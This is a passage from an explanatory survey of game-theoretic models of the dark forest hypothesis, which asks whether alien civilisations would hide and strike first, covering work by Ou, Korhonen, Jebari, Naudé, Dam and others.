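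Kent answers that species would differ in caution, so some would attack at once and others would watch for a long time first. Even a species that preferred to hide might kill a noisy neighbour before it drew worse predators to the area. Kent does not model this mixture, and he admits that silence is not evidently the most likely outcome. He claims only that selection may have greatly reduced the number of conspicuous civilisations.

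### Threats that appear within a year

A civilisation that travelled fast enough would have a special reason to fear newcomers. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Chris Reiss and Justin Feng imagine a society that lives aboard ships moving at very nearly the speed of light, c. Relativity slows the clocks on a ship moving at speed v by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which reaches 10,000 when v is within about five parts in a billion of c. A ship that accelerated at roughly Earth's gravity would reach that speed in ten years of its own time, and its passengers could cross the Galaxy in about a century of their lives, including stops.

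Humans went from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes in roughly 10,000 years. Passengers on a ship heading towards Earth at that speed would see all of it happen in less than a year. They might set out for a region with no technology and find, a few months later by their own clocks, that somebody there could put objects in their path.

Those objects could be simple. A 100-kilogram rock at rest in the Galaxy would strike the ship with about 10²³ joules, comparable to the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The ship could hardly swerve to avoid it. If its passengers can tolerate an acceleration of only about Earth's gravity, it can move less than 50,000 kilometres sideways in a year of Galactic time. Reiss and Feng conclude that such a society would have a strong motive to hide, or to send out berserkers against possible enemies before those enemies became dangerous.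 They leave open how this would change a game-theoretic analysis.

They also point out that the ship would be hard to hit because it follows so closely behind its own light. After a year's flight, its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did. An attacker would have to predict its course well in advance, and the crew could make that course unpredictable.

The motive is also limited to societies that choose to live this way. Reiss and Feng start from travellers with finite lifespans who want to see their friends again, while a machine could switch itself off for a slow journey. Hiding would also be difficult. They estimate that accelerating one ship with the mass of a kilometre-wide asteroid takes about 10²² watts, roughly a forty-thousandth of the Sun's output. They imagine stations along the route beaming this power to the ship.

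Pre-emption looks more practical for such a society, because machines at those stations would operate in ordinary time and could watch young civilisations develop. Reiss and Feng suggest that the travellers would want "some autonomous measures to handle threats as they emerge". If a crew spent one day discussing a warning, 27 years would pass at the station that sent it, so the machines there would have to decide on their own whom to attack.

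## The dark forest as a game between two civilisations

Reiss and Feng's travellers have a special reason to strike first, because a new threat can appear within months by their clocks. In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*, the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gives a reason that would apply to any civilisation. He compares the universe to a forest at night, full of armed hunters who shoot whoever they find because they dare not wait to learn who it is. According to the dark forest hypothesis, civilisations hide, and they destroy any others they detect, because none can verify another's intentions.

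### Liu's axioms

Luo Ji, a sociologist in the novel, derives this from two axioms. The first is that survival is the primary need of civilisation. The second is that civilisations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays constant. Two other concepts explain why neighbouring civilisations can't simply reach an agreement.

One is the chain of suspicion. Suppose two peaceful civilisations, A and B, have found each other. A doesn't know that B is peaceful. Even if A did know, B might still attack out of fear, so A has to worry about B's fear, B has to worry about A's worry, and so on. People on Earth can often settle such doubts by talking, but a question and answer between stars takes years or centuries.

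The other is the technological explosion, in which a civilisation that is weak today may overtake its neighbours in less time than a message or a fleet needs to travel between them. Humans went from the first radio sets to the first interplanetary probes in about sixty years. A cautious neighbour therefore can't ignore a young civilisation just because it looks backward.

### Why the axioms are not enough

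Luo Ji concludes that any civilisation must hide and must destroy whatever it finds. Ou (2026) shows in *Dark Forest Theory* that this does not follow from the two axioms, since there are situations in which both are true and peace is still stable. Ou checked the formal steps with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions fit the real universe.

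Peace is stable, for instance, if civilisations can verify each other's goodwill, or if defence is so much easier than attack that strikes almost never succeed. It is also stable if an outside power destroys enough attackers, or if neighbours interact so often that each gains more from lasting peace than from a single successful attack.

Ou makes the last case precise. Let each side earn w per round if both show restraint, g for striking a neighbour that shows restraint, and p if both strike, with g the largest and p the smallest. If a strike brings retaliation in every later round, restraint is the best policy when

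rate of discounting × round-trip delay ≤ ln((g − p)/(g − w)).

With g = 3, w = 2 and p = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.69. Neighbours four light-years apart could then stay at peace even if they discounted the future by 8 per cent a year. At a thousand light-years, they could discount it by only about 0.03 per cent a year. A machine that expected to last a billion years might be that patient. But the argument also requires the victim to survive the first strike and retaliate, so it does not apply to weapons that would exterminate the victim.

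To get from the axioms to the dark forest, Ou adds five conditions:

1. No authority can enforce agreements between civilisations.
2. No civilisation can verify another's intentions, because a hostile one can send any message that a friendly one could.
3. Nothing travels faster than light, so checking on a neighbour takes a very long time.
4. A civilisation's capabilities can grow explosively while the others are still checking.
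5. In some circumstances, striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival.

The fifth condition requires only that such circumstances exist. Ou then works out what they are, so the condition does not assume the conclusion. The calculation does not use Liu's second axiom. In Ou's version, fear is enough to motivate an attack, whereas Smith and others read the hypothesis as a struggle over scarce resources. Fear as a motive also distinguishes the dark forest from Berezin's expander, which destroys others because it has a use for what they occupy.

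### When striking beats waiting

Two civilisations have located each other, and each can strike or wait. Let q be the chance that a strike destroys its target, which Ou assumes is the same for both sides. Let K be what a civilisation loses by striking, M what it loses by going extinct, and r the chance that the other side strikes.

A civilisation that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike succeeds, so its expected loss is rqM.

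A civilisation that strikes loses K whatever the outcome. If the strike hits, the civilisation is safe. If the strike misses, which happens with probability 1 − q, the civilisation has revealed itself, and the target's return strike succeeds with probability q, causing a further loss of M. The expected loss from striking is therefore (1 − q)qM + K.

Striking is better when its expected loss is the smaller of the two:

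(1 − q)qM + K < rqM

Dividing both sides by qM gives Ou's threshold:

r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

If a civilisation would lose almost nothing by shooting, it should shoot when the chance that the other side will shoot is greater than the chance that its own shot will miss.

However terrible extinction is, a tiny risk of it doesn't necessarily justify a strike, because a failed strike also risks extinction. Raising M makes both options worse in the same proportion and shrinks only the last term of the threshold, K/(qM), so the threshold never falls below 1 − q.

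Suppose that 10 per cent of civilisations strike regardless of what others do, and that K is negligible. Then r is 0.1 if all the others wait, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if each of the others is equally likely to strike or wait, and 1 if everyone strikes. The table gives the resulting chance of extinction for a civilisation choosing whether to strike or wait.

| Chance that a strike succeeds (q) | It strikes | It waits, and only the 10% strike | It waits, and the rest are equally likely to strike or wait | It waits, and everyone strikes |
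|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 3% | 16.5% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 6% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 4.75% | 9.5% | 52% | 95% |

At q = 0.3, waiting is the better reply if the other side waits, and striking is the better reply if it strikes, so mutual waiting and mutual striking are both stable. Game theorists call an action risk-dominant if it is the better choice when the other side is equally likely to do either. Here waiting is risk-dominant, since 16.5 per cent is less than 21 per cent.

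At q = 0.6 both outcomes are still stable, but striking is now risk-dominant. At q = 0.95 a civilisation does better to strike even if all its peaceful neighbours wait, because the unconditional attackers alone are more dangerous than a return strike. Mutual striking is then the only stable outcome. Striking becomes risk-dominant at q = 0.45, and restraint stops being stable at q = 0.9.

Ou's formula understates the risk of attacking. The loss from striking does not contain r, so it leaves out the possibility that the other side has already launched. This matters over interstellar distances, because a weapon aimed at a target fifty light-years away takes at least fifty years to arrive and cannot stop anything the target launches before then. The real threshold is therefore higher than Ou's, and probably rises with distance.

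### How far suspicion spreads

The chain of suspicion seems to push r towards 1, however few civilisations always strike. If 10 per cent always strike, and the others strike with a probability equal to their current fear of attack, r rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, then to 0.271, and passes 0.9 after twenty-one rounds.

An earlier version of Ou's derivation made this argument, and Ou corrected it in September 2026. The argument works only if some peaceful civilisations would strike with almost no provocation. If all peaceful civilisations are alike, they share one threshold. At q = 0.6 that threshold is 0.4, and since r starts at 0.1, none of them has reason to strike or to expect the others to, so the chain never starts. At q = 0.95 the threshold is 0.05, and everyone strikes immediately.

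A subtler version of the chain returns if civilisations can't measure q exactly. One that estimates q at 0.89 must consider that its neighbour's estimate may be above 0.9, where striking is the only sensible choice. One that estimates 0.87 has to worry about a neighbour at 0.89, and so on down. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that in games like this one, small measurement errors lead both players to the risk-dominant action. Here, both civilisations would strike whenever their estimate of q was above 0.45.

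This is the best argument for expecting war at q = 0.6, where peace is also stable and leaves both sides better off. But it requires each civilisation to know the rules of the game and how the other's measurements go wrong, which is a strong assumption about two species that have never met.

### Hiding without shooting

A civilisation that nobody has found yet can broadcast or keep quiet. In Ou's model, hiding is better when

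(extra chance of detection from broadcasting) × (extra risk of extinction once detected) × M > B + C,

where B is the benefit of contact and C is the cost of hiding.

The left side is above zero as long as some hostile civilisations exist and broadcasting makes detection likelier. Strikes don't have to succeed often for hiding to be the better choice. With 10 per cent unconditional attackers and q = 0.3, detection adds about 3 percentage points to the risk of extinction, even if every peaceful civilisation shows restraint. If broadcasting makes detection only one percentage point likelier, it adds three chances in 10,000 of extinction. Hiding is then better for any civilisation that values its survival at more than about 3,300 times B + C. Yet at the same q, restraint is the risk-dominant choice after contact. The universe could therefore be silent because every civilisation is hiding, even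 though very few would attack.

The weak point is Ou's assumption that M is so much larger than B that no gain from contact can compare with survival. A young species might hope that an older one would teach it how to avoid destroying itself, and that benefit would be on the same scale as M.

Another objection is that hiding may be impossible. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, points out that space is nearly transparent, so nobody has to wait for a radio message to find an inhabited world. Astronomers are considering how to use the Sun's gravity as a lens, which might show oceans and mountains on planets around other stars. An advanced civilisation could build far larger telescopes or send probes. If it wanted to exterminate its rivals, it could examine every star and strike wherever it found someone, so keeping quiet would not save Earth.

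Smith estimates that seeing details one centimetre across from ten light-years away would take an array of telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit. Finding a city requires far less detail. By the same optics, an array about 5,000 kilometres across could in principle separate features ten kilometres apart at that distance, if it collected enough light. Detecting the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere would take a much smaller instrument.

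One reply is that a civilisation can hide its technology even if it can't hide its planet. A hunter that sees oxygen knows there is life, but not whether it will ever produce a rival. Ou's inequality also requires only that a quiet civilisation be harder to find than a loud one. The reply gets weaker as telescopes improve. If a hunter can pick out cities or industrial pollution from afar, a civilisation gains little by not sending radio signals.

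Smith asks who would be left to do the exterminating if everyone avoided building large, visible structures. This is a problem for Liu's story, which needs civilisations that are powerful enough to destroy others at will but can't find them unless they broadcast. A weaker version is easier to defend, since a few hidden attackers with small weapons would be enough to make broadcasting unwise. Smith thinks it makes sense to hide from a few exterminators, as Brin and others had suggested, but he rejects the claim that everyone has good reason to become one.

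### The Hobbesian trap

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a common authority attack one another out of fear as well as greed. In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will strike first. In *A Game of Stars* (2018), Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that first contact with aliens could become such a trap.

In Liu's novel, civilisations cannot trust a friendly message because an enemy could send the same one. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis instead doubt that the receiver could understand the message. They draw on a view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from their use in a context. People can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do as they talk, but two civilisations that only exchange signals have no shared context to learn from. Without communication,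 fear may drive both sides to choose the risk-dominant action and destroy each other.

They conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk (a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future). They also call knowledge of an alien civilisation's location an information hazard (true information that is dangerous to spread), because anyone who had it could send a message on everyone else's behalf.

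Centuries of contact might make translation possible, but even a perfect translation would not expose a liar. A visible sacrifice might, such as giving away valuable technology or disarming in full view. Ou shows that such a signal is credible if gaining trust is worth the sacrifice to a friendly sender but not to a hostile one. It would also need less translation than a promise, although an alien might still misread it.

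*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes the 2018 argument as applying the two-player game of the Cold War, with war as its risk-dominant outcome, to first contact. In Ou's terms, this means a high q. During the Cold War, both sides spent heavily on submarines and protected silos so that neither could destroy the other's weapons in one strike, which kept q low and made restraint safer. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's conclusion therefore depends on whether a civilisation that can strike across interstellar space can also be sure of leaving no one to strike back, which nobody knows.

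Like Ou's theorem, their game has only two players, so it leaves out retaliation by witnesses. Jebari and Asker are more hopeful in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). They think finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many unseen ones, and perhaps that something keeps them from attacking.

### Simulated civilisations that model each other

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) tested the trap with a computer simulation of two civilisations. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that grows along an S-shaped curve, and a higher level lets it see and strike further. At each step, the program randomly picks one civilisation to act, and that civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack always succeeds if the attacker is stronger and the target is within range, and always fails if the attacker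 is weaker. Hiding makes a civilisation look less advanced than it is.

A civilisation that reasons at level 1 assumes that its neighbour acts at random, while one that reasons at level 2 assumes that its neighbour reasons at level 1. A civilisation loses 1 point if its neighbour destroys it. Kuusela and Roy call a civilisation selfish if it loses no points by attacking, and weakly universalist if it loses 0.1 points, a penalty that mainly represents moral reluctance.

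In some experiments, a strong civilisation faced a weaker one that might soon overtake it. When both were selfish, the strong one always attacked. When both were weakly universalist and the strong one reasoned at level 1, it attacked more often the surer it was that its neighbour would overtake it. When it reasoned at level 2, it never attacked, because it understood that its neighbour would have nothing to gain from a war.

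Kuusela and Roy then made each civilisation think there was an even chance that the other was selfish, though both were in fact weakly universalist. When the strong civilisation thought it very likely that the weak one would overtake it, it now attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of trials, depending on what it thought the weak one believed. The weak civilisation, which had almost never hidden before, now hid in roughly 30 to 50 per cent of trials.

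The margin of error on the attack figures is just under 25 percentage points, so the rates mean little. The change from no attacks is more convincing, because attacks appeared in all four versions of the experiment in which overtaking looked most likely. The paper's title is somewhat misleading, because higher-order reasoning stopped the attacks when the strong civilisation knew its neighbour's values, but they returned when it was unsure of those values.

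The simulation also makes attacking easier than it would be between real stars. Strikes and observations are instantaneous, each side knows where the other is, and a stronger attacker can't miss. *MAD with Aliens?* had argued that attackers would hold back partly because the target might grow stronger before the weapons arrived. Kuusela and Roy deliberately leave out that delay.

Ou's simulations include delays and a larger population, and they show how much depends on whether the two sides are equally strong. In the first, a hundred civilisations of equal strength pass on their habits to successors. With 10 per cent of them hostile and q = 0.7, broadcasting almost disappeared, but so did striking by the non-hostile civilisations, even though the theorem makes striking risk-dominant at that value. The theorem assumes that both sides have found each other, whereas in the simulation a civilisation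 that struck whatever it found mostly killed others that didn't know it existed, and its failed strikes made enemies.

In the second simulation, civilisations grow at different rates and choose by Ou's formulas. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68 per cent of those they found that were at most a fifth of their size, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Removing all the hostile civilisations made no real difference to how often the others struck. Only 13 per cent of newcomers survived for a hundred steps.

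Adjusting Ou's threshold for unequal strength explains this pattern. If the strong side's strikes succeed with probability s and the weak side's with probability u, the strong side should strike when

r > 1 − s + K/(uM).

Ou set K at 0.0005 of M. With s = 0.99 and u = 0.01, the threshold is 0.06, so a modest fear is enough to justify a strike. Raising K to 0.05 of M lifts the threshold to about 5, which no probability can reach. In Ou's simulation, that change cut first strikes by non-hostile civilisations from 36 per cent of all discoveries to 1 per cent. An old power's restraint towards a young species might therefore depend on whether striking would leave it noticeably worse off.

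### Naudé's alien AI

The economist Wim Naudé assumes that it would cost nothing. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as humans in every area, and that it will threaten our existence. One of his two arguments is that aliens will race to colonise the Galaxy. The other is the dark forest, which he presents as two small games.

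In the first game, Earth broadcasts or stays silent. If it broadcasts, the alien can reply, stay silent or destroy Earth. Every outcome is worth zero to both sides except destruction, which brings Earth a loss and the alien a gain. In the second game, the alien has discovered Earth and must decide whether to strike. If it does nothing, Earth can strike and gain from it. Naudé concludes that Earth should keep quiet and that an alien that discovers Earth should attack.

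His conclusion follows directly from the payoffs he chose. In these games a strike involves no loss, never fails and always brings a gain, so any player who prefers a gain to no gain will launch one. Naudé describes the gain as the value of preventing a future hostile act by Earth. But in the first game Earth has no opportunity to attack, and the alien still gains by destroying it. If the gain measured the danger from Earth, it would be Ou's rqM, the expected loss from waiting. Subtracting the losses from launching the strike and risking a return strike would then give Ou's inequality, and whether the alien should attack would depend on r and q.

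Naudé says the situation closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. He mentions that a strike could reveal the attacker's location but leaves this risk out of the payoffs. In Ou's game, by contrast, a civilisation does best to hold back if the other holds back, unless a strike is nearly certain to succeed.

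Both games work the same way whether the alien is a machine or a biological species. Naudé allows that machines might not see each other as threats, and that we may be projecting a human fear of rivals onto them. A machine that kept copies of itself around many stars might also have more reason for restraint than a biological species, since an enemy would have little chance of destroying every copy in one strike.

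He nevertheless recommends that humanity speed up its development of AI as a precaution, and keep its economy growing until it can expand into the Galaxy. The few decades gained would hardly matter against an opponent with a head start of millions of years, and he accepts that our own AI might destroy us first. He also advises humanity to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, which would be hard while settling other stars.

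## Third parties that no one has detected

The games of Ou and Naudé have only two players, so an attacker that destroys its target has nothing more to fear. A real attacker couldn't be sure of that, because it might have missed an outpost, or someone it had never detected might have been watching.

### Survivors and witnesses

Janne Korhonen argues in *MAD with Aliens?* that these two risks would deter most preventive attacks, which target civilisations that might become dangerous later. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side dares to attack because the other could still hit back.) His argument does not cover attackers that act out of hatred or carelessness, or that are too advanced for anyone to harm.

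Korhonen reasons that destroying a species that can never do harm adds nothing to the attacker's security, while a species that can do harm may also be able to retaliate. A harmless species could become dangerous later, but he argues that an attack meant to prevent this would arrive late. If the Galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. With 100,000 civilisations, it would be almost 900 years old. He expects humans to gain a permanent foothold in space within one or two centuries, so weapons launched in response to our first radio signals might miss settlements that did not exist when the signals left.

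Any survivors would know that somebody was willing to exterminate them. Korhonen says that five thousand people could grow back to seven billion in little more than 700 years at one per cent a year. This is a mistake, since it would take about 1,400 years at one per cent and 700 at two, but either is a short time for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. The attacker could leave sentinels behind to hunt survivors, but that would make the operation larger and less certain.

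Even a complete extermination might have witnesses. A civilisation that wipes out a harmless neighbour shows everyone watching that it is a danger to them too, and some may decide to destroy it first. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are relatives, such as the victim's colonies or the attacker's own. The attacker's colonies would have reason to worry, because they compete with it for the same kinds of habitat and might suffer if someone else took revenge on the whole species. A closer target would have less time to prepare, but if civilisations are that close together, there are probably more witnesses.

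The target might also be bait. A sixteenth-century raider who saw yachts off a modern seaside resort might wrongly conclude that his war galleon was safe. Korhonen suggests that an attacker could be misled in the same way, because an advanced civilisation could build a decoy that looked like a young one, or quietly watch a real one, to see who attacked. Attacking any species that looked weak would then be risky. Even if only a few civilisations did this, the risk would matter to an attacker that had little to gain.

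Korhonen combines the risks by multiplying four probabilities: that the attacker has identified every target it needs to hit, that it hits them, that it permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and that no witness is able and willing to strike. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of a counterattack is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 34 per cent. For comparison, he estimates from nuclear strategy that threatening 1 to 10 per cent of what a society has is enough to deter it. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's population.

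Korhonen's formula gives the chance that something goes wrong for the attacker, which is higher than the chance that somebody hits back. Survivors may not know where the attack came from, or may prefer to hide, as he allows. If only half of the failures led to a counterattack, 18.5 per cent would become about 9 per cent. The formula also leaves out the danger of waiting. An 18.5 per cent risk looks acceptable if the neighbour will almost certainly attack, but terrible if it probably never will.

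Witnesses may also leave the punishment to one another. Suppose that each of N witnesses gains v if anyone removes the attacker, but any witness that acts loses c. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If all the witnesses follow the same strategy, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (c/v)^(N/(N−1)). When c is half of v, that chance is 75 per cent for two witnesses and falls towards 50 per cent as more are added. An attacker in a crowded galaxy is therefore not necessarily more likely to be punished. Navarro and Pereau, in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, apply the same dilemma to the decision to destroy a newly discovered planet, which everyone might also prefer to leave to someone else.

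### One neighbour as evidence of many

Korhonen's attacker has to guess whether anyone else would witness the attack. If Jebari and Asker are right that one nearby civilisation suggests many unseen ones, finding the target is evidence that there are witnesses.

A rough calculation supports them. Korhonen treats the Galaxy as a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, which has nearly two million times the volume of a sphere 100 light-years in radius. If the Galaxy held only ten other civilisations, scattered at random, the chance that any of them lay within 100 light-years of Earth would be about one in 190,000. Finding one that close would make such a low number very hard to believe. The main exception is a neighbour that shares an origin with life on Earth, for instance because life travelled from one planet to the other. Such a neighbour would provide little evidence about the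 rest of the Galaxy. The selection effect that spoils Earth as evidence does not apply to a neighbour, because humans would exist whether or not they had one.

Jebari and Asker then infer that something may be keeping all these civilisations from attacking, because the neighbour is still alive even though many others could presumably have found it. If both sides conclude that the other is unlikely to attack, neither has to strike out of fear, and they avoid the Hobbesian trap that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis described. It helps that each civilisation has just found one close neighbour, because each can then work out what the other has probably inferred.

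It is safer to infer from one civilisation that there are many than to infer from many that they show restraint. The neighbour may have become detectable only recently, as Earth did, and weapons may already be on their way to it. Old powers that can hurt one another might show restraint among themselves but not towards a newcomer that can't hurt anyone. Civilisations may also be numerous because most of them hide, in which case their survival shows that hiding works, not that being found is safe.

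Jebari and Asker do not specify the mechanism, but *Dark Forest Theory* indicates how strong it would have to be. In Ou's game, a strike succeeds with probability q. Waiting carries a risk of at most q, and striking carries a risk of (1 − q)q. If an outside power also destroys attackers with probability q², the total risk of striking is (1 − q)q + q² = q, so a strike can no longer reduce the danger. The outside power would have to destroy 36 per cent of attackers at q = 0.6 and about 90 per cent at q = 0.95, so unseen enforcers would have to be most reliable where the temptation to strike is greatest. They might not have to act quickly, however. In a 2010 model of two hostile groups, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel found that a promise of outside intervention makes peace easier to sustain even when the intervention comes late.

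### The open roster

In a preprint, Harvey Dam, of the University of Utah's school of computing, asks what an attacker can conclude if it assumes nothing about the parties it has not detected. The preprint describes an open roster, in which no agent knows that its list of other agents is complete. Any agent that can do harm takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero, so others could in principle detect it. But nobody can be certain of having found everyone nearby, and a newcomer may not be visible yet because its light takes time to arrive.

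Dam read sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first, some about aliens and some about human conflict, and found that ten of them assume a fixed set of players. Dam did not choose the sixteen by any rule, so the count is weak evidence about the literature as a whole. The exceptions include Korhonen and Chao Yu, who revised the dark forest hypothesis in 2015. Yu pointed out that a hunter who shoots a child may attract other hunters who are looking for the shooter, and concluded that a civilisation that discovers another should avoid contact with it and neither observe nor destroy it.

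In Dam's model, an agent has located a neighbour, meaning that it believes it could damage the neighbour by attacking. The agent commits to one of three courses: strike the neighbour in every step until it is gone, collaborate with it, or do neither. A step is the time within which a nearby agent could respond. The agent wants to keep making decisions for as long as possible, so Dam scores each course by the expected number of steps that the agent is still there to begin.

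Unseen agents can affect this score by attacking the deciding agent, destroying the neighbour, or helping the deciding agent survive. What they do may depend on the course the deciding agent chose, and nothing it has observed rules out any pattern of behaviour.

Dam asks how much probability the agent can give to such interference before the course that looks best without it stops being a safe choice. The answer uses four quantities:

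- n is the number of steps after the first.
- a is the chance that the agent gets through a step in which nobody attacks it, since it might also die by accident.
- m is the margin, the number of extra expected steps that the better of two courses gives if no unseen agent acts.
- w is the probability that an unseen agent acts in any of the three ways.

The course that is better without interference remains better under every belief about the unseen agents if, and only if,

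w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1)).

The formula requires at least two later steps and does not apply if the agent already knows that one of the two courses would destroy it.

### Striking a known aggressor

Dam's example is the case in which striking first looks most justified. The neighbour is certain to attack in each of the two steps after the first (n = 2). Its attack succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the agent's strike succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If nobody attacks, the agent survives a step with probability a = 0.9.

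Nobody attacks the agent in the first step, so it reaches the second with probability 0.9 whatever it does. If it has struck, the neighbour is gone with probability 0.9, and the agent's chance of reaching the third step is 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.73. If it has done neither, the neighbour is still there and attacks, so the agent's chance of reaching the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008.

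| | Start of first step | Start of second | Start of third | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, no unseen agent acts | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
| Do neither, no unseen agent acts | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |
| Strike, least favourable case | 1 | 0.9 | almost 0 | 1.9 |
| Do neither, least favourable case | 1 | 0.9 | almost 0.9 | 2.8 |

The first two rows give a margin m of 0.722 steps. The last two show the most that unseen agents could weaken the case for striking. One of these agents destroys the neighbour in the first step, before it can attack anyone, so the strike is unnecessary. Others kill the agent if it has struck and protect it almost perfectly if it has done neither. Doing neither is then better by 0.9 steps, or a(n − 1).

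If the agent gives this case probability w and otherwise expects no interference, its expected gain from striking is

(1 − w)m − w · a(n − 1).

The gain reaches zero at w = 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445. Below that, striking is better whatever the agent believes about the unseen parties. If the least favourable case has an even chance of being true, doing neither is better by 0.09 steps.

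The threshold is below one half for any two courses, not only for strikes. Every course gives the agent more than 1 + a steps, because nobody attacks it in the first step and no later attack is certain to succeed. No course gives more than 1 + a + a(n − 1). The margin m is therefore smaller than a(n − 1), so unseen agents can always take away more steps than the better course adds.

The guarantee weakens over longer periods. For the same aggressor, the threshold is 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred. An agent whose chance of survival falls by a tenth at each step lasts only about ten steps on average, even in peace, so the gain from striking levels off at about 7.3 steps. The possible loss from striking keeps growing as the period lengthens, because an unseen protector could keep the agent alive to the end.

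Even below the threshold, the agent can't know that striking is the better course, because the least favourable case, however unlikely, fits everything it has observed. Experience is of limited help, since the agent sees only what followed the course it took, not what would have followed the other. Dam shows that hindsight can sometimes still settle which course was better, but that civilisations would learn little more by pooling their records, because every record lacks the outcome of the course not taken.

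### Why unseen helpers matter

In Dam's model, an unseen helper can be as good a reason not to strike as the unseen attackers that most writers on the dark forest worry about, because a strike might deprive the agent of a protector it never knew it had. Over long periods, helpers matter more than attackers, because an attacker can take only the time the agent would otherwise have had, about ten steps in the example, while a helper can add as many steps as the period contains.

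If the agent were sure that nobody would help it, the thresholds for striking the aggressor would rise to 0.471 over two later steps, 0.473 over six and 0.474 over two hundred. They hardly change with time because the greatest possible loss and the margin both level off. Dam also gives a combined condition for an agent that is unsure whether helpers exist. Over two hundred steps, each percentage point of belief in cases with helpers uses up as much of the margin as twelve points of belief in cases without them.

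Helpers make an even bigger difference to collaboration. Suppose the neighbour is a willing partner and working with it removes all risk from accidents. Over sixty later steps, with no unseen helpers, collaborating is better than doing neither whenever the agent believes that unseen agents have at most a 0.85 chance of acting. This threshold is high because a partnership can add about forty-five steps, while an agent on its own has only about ten to lose. It drops to 0.459 once unseen helpers are possible, because one of them might give the same protection to an agent that stayed out of the partnership.

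These results depend on how effective the help can be. If helpers could raise the agent's chance of getting through a step to 99 per cent at most, the threshold for striking the aggressor would never fall below about 0.076, however long the period. Dam notes that some agents may value another's survival, but does not otherwise explain who would help a stranger or why. A powerful witness might, for example, want to keep a young civilisation alive to study it, as Lane's information gatherers would for a time.

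### When replies are slow

Dam's basic threshold applies when an unseen agent could be as close as the neighbour. If every unseen agent were too far away for its response to arrive before later step D, the two courses would face the same interference until then, and a(n − D) would replace a(n − 1) in the formula. For the aggressor over six later steps, the threshold would rise from 0.398 at D = 1 to 0.453, 0.525, 0.623 and 0.768 at D = 5. If a step lasted a century, D = 3 would mean that no unseen agent lay within about 150 light-years, and the case for striking would still hold at an even chance of interference, which is below the threshold of 0.525.

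The agent can sometimes know which course is better before any response can arrive, but only if it is sure that nobody is closer. With D = 2 and no helpers, it could then be sure that striking the aggressor is at least as good as doing neither over two later steps. On an open roster, however, it can never rule out a closer party. It can only judge one unlikely, with more confidence if it has searched well or has reliable allies who have searched too.

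Delay therefore makes striking riskier in Korhonen's argument, because the victim has time to spread and arm itself, but in Dam's it puts off the response of unseen third parties and so makes the course that looks best without them safer to choose. Dam's attacker already knows the chance that its strike will succeed, so the model leaves out the uncertainty about the target that Korhonen thinks delay creates.

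### A weak attacker that turns away a strong one

Dam constructs a case in which attacking a neighbour protects the attacker without frightening anyone, though one might expect that an attack could only provoke unseen hostile agents unless it frightened them.

In this case, the neighbour is harmless. A strong unseen attacker knows where the agent is and has one attack, which it wants to use where it expects to destroy the most, either on the agent or on a target elsewhere. The attack would succeed 99 per cent of the time, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of still being there when it lands, so attacking the agent is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, compared with 0.847 for the target elsewhere. If the agent does neither, the attacker attacks it, and the agent can expect to be there at the start of only 1.97 of seven steps.

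If the agent strikes its neighbour, it reveals its location to a weak attacker, which fires first and has about a 10 per cent chance of success. The agent may then be dead before the strong attacker's shot arrives, which lowers the value of attacking it to 0.803. That is less than 0.847, so the strong attacker goes elsewhere, and the agent is alive at the start of 4.87 steps on average.

Ecologists have described prey that are safer because their predators get in one another's way, so the idea is not far-fetched. But the conditions are very narrow. The target elsewhere has to be worth between 0.803 and 0.891, and the strong attacker has to know in advance that the weak one will fire first. Nobody could plan a strike around this, because a strike would be at least as likely to reveal whoever launched it to a strong attacker as to a weak one. Dam is meant to show that a strike can turn unseen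 attackers away even if they all act for sensible reasons and have nothing to fear from the agent. An argument for restraint is therefore incomplete if it assumes that strikes can only provoke third parties.

### What the threshold can and cannot decide

Below 0.445, striking is the better choice even under the least favourable belief about what unseen parties might do, so the agent can ignore the details of their behaviour. Those details matter above 0.445, but striking may still be much better, so the figure is not the point at which an agent should stop striking. Dam says explicitly that the results do not recommend any course of action.

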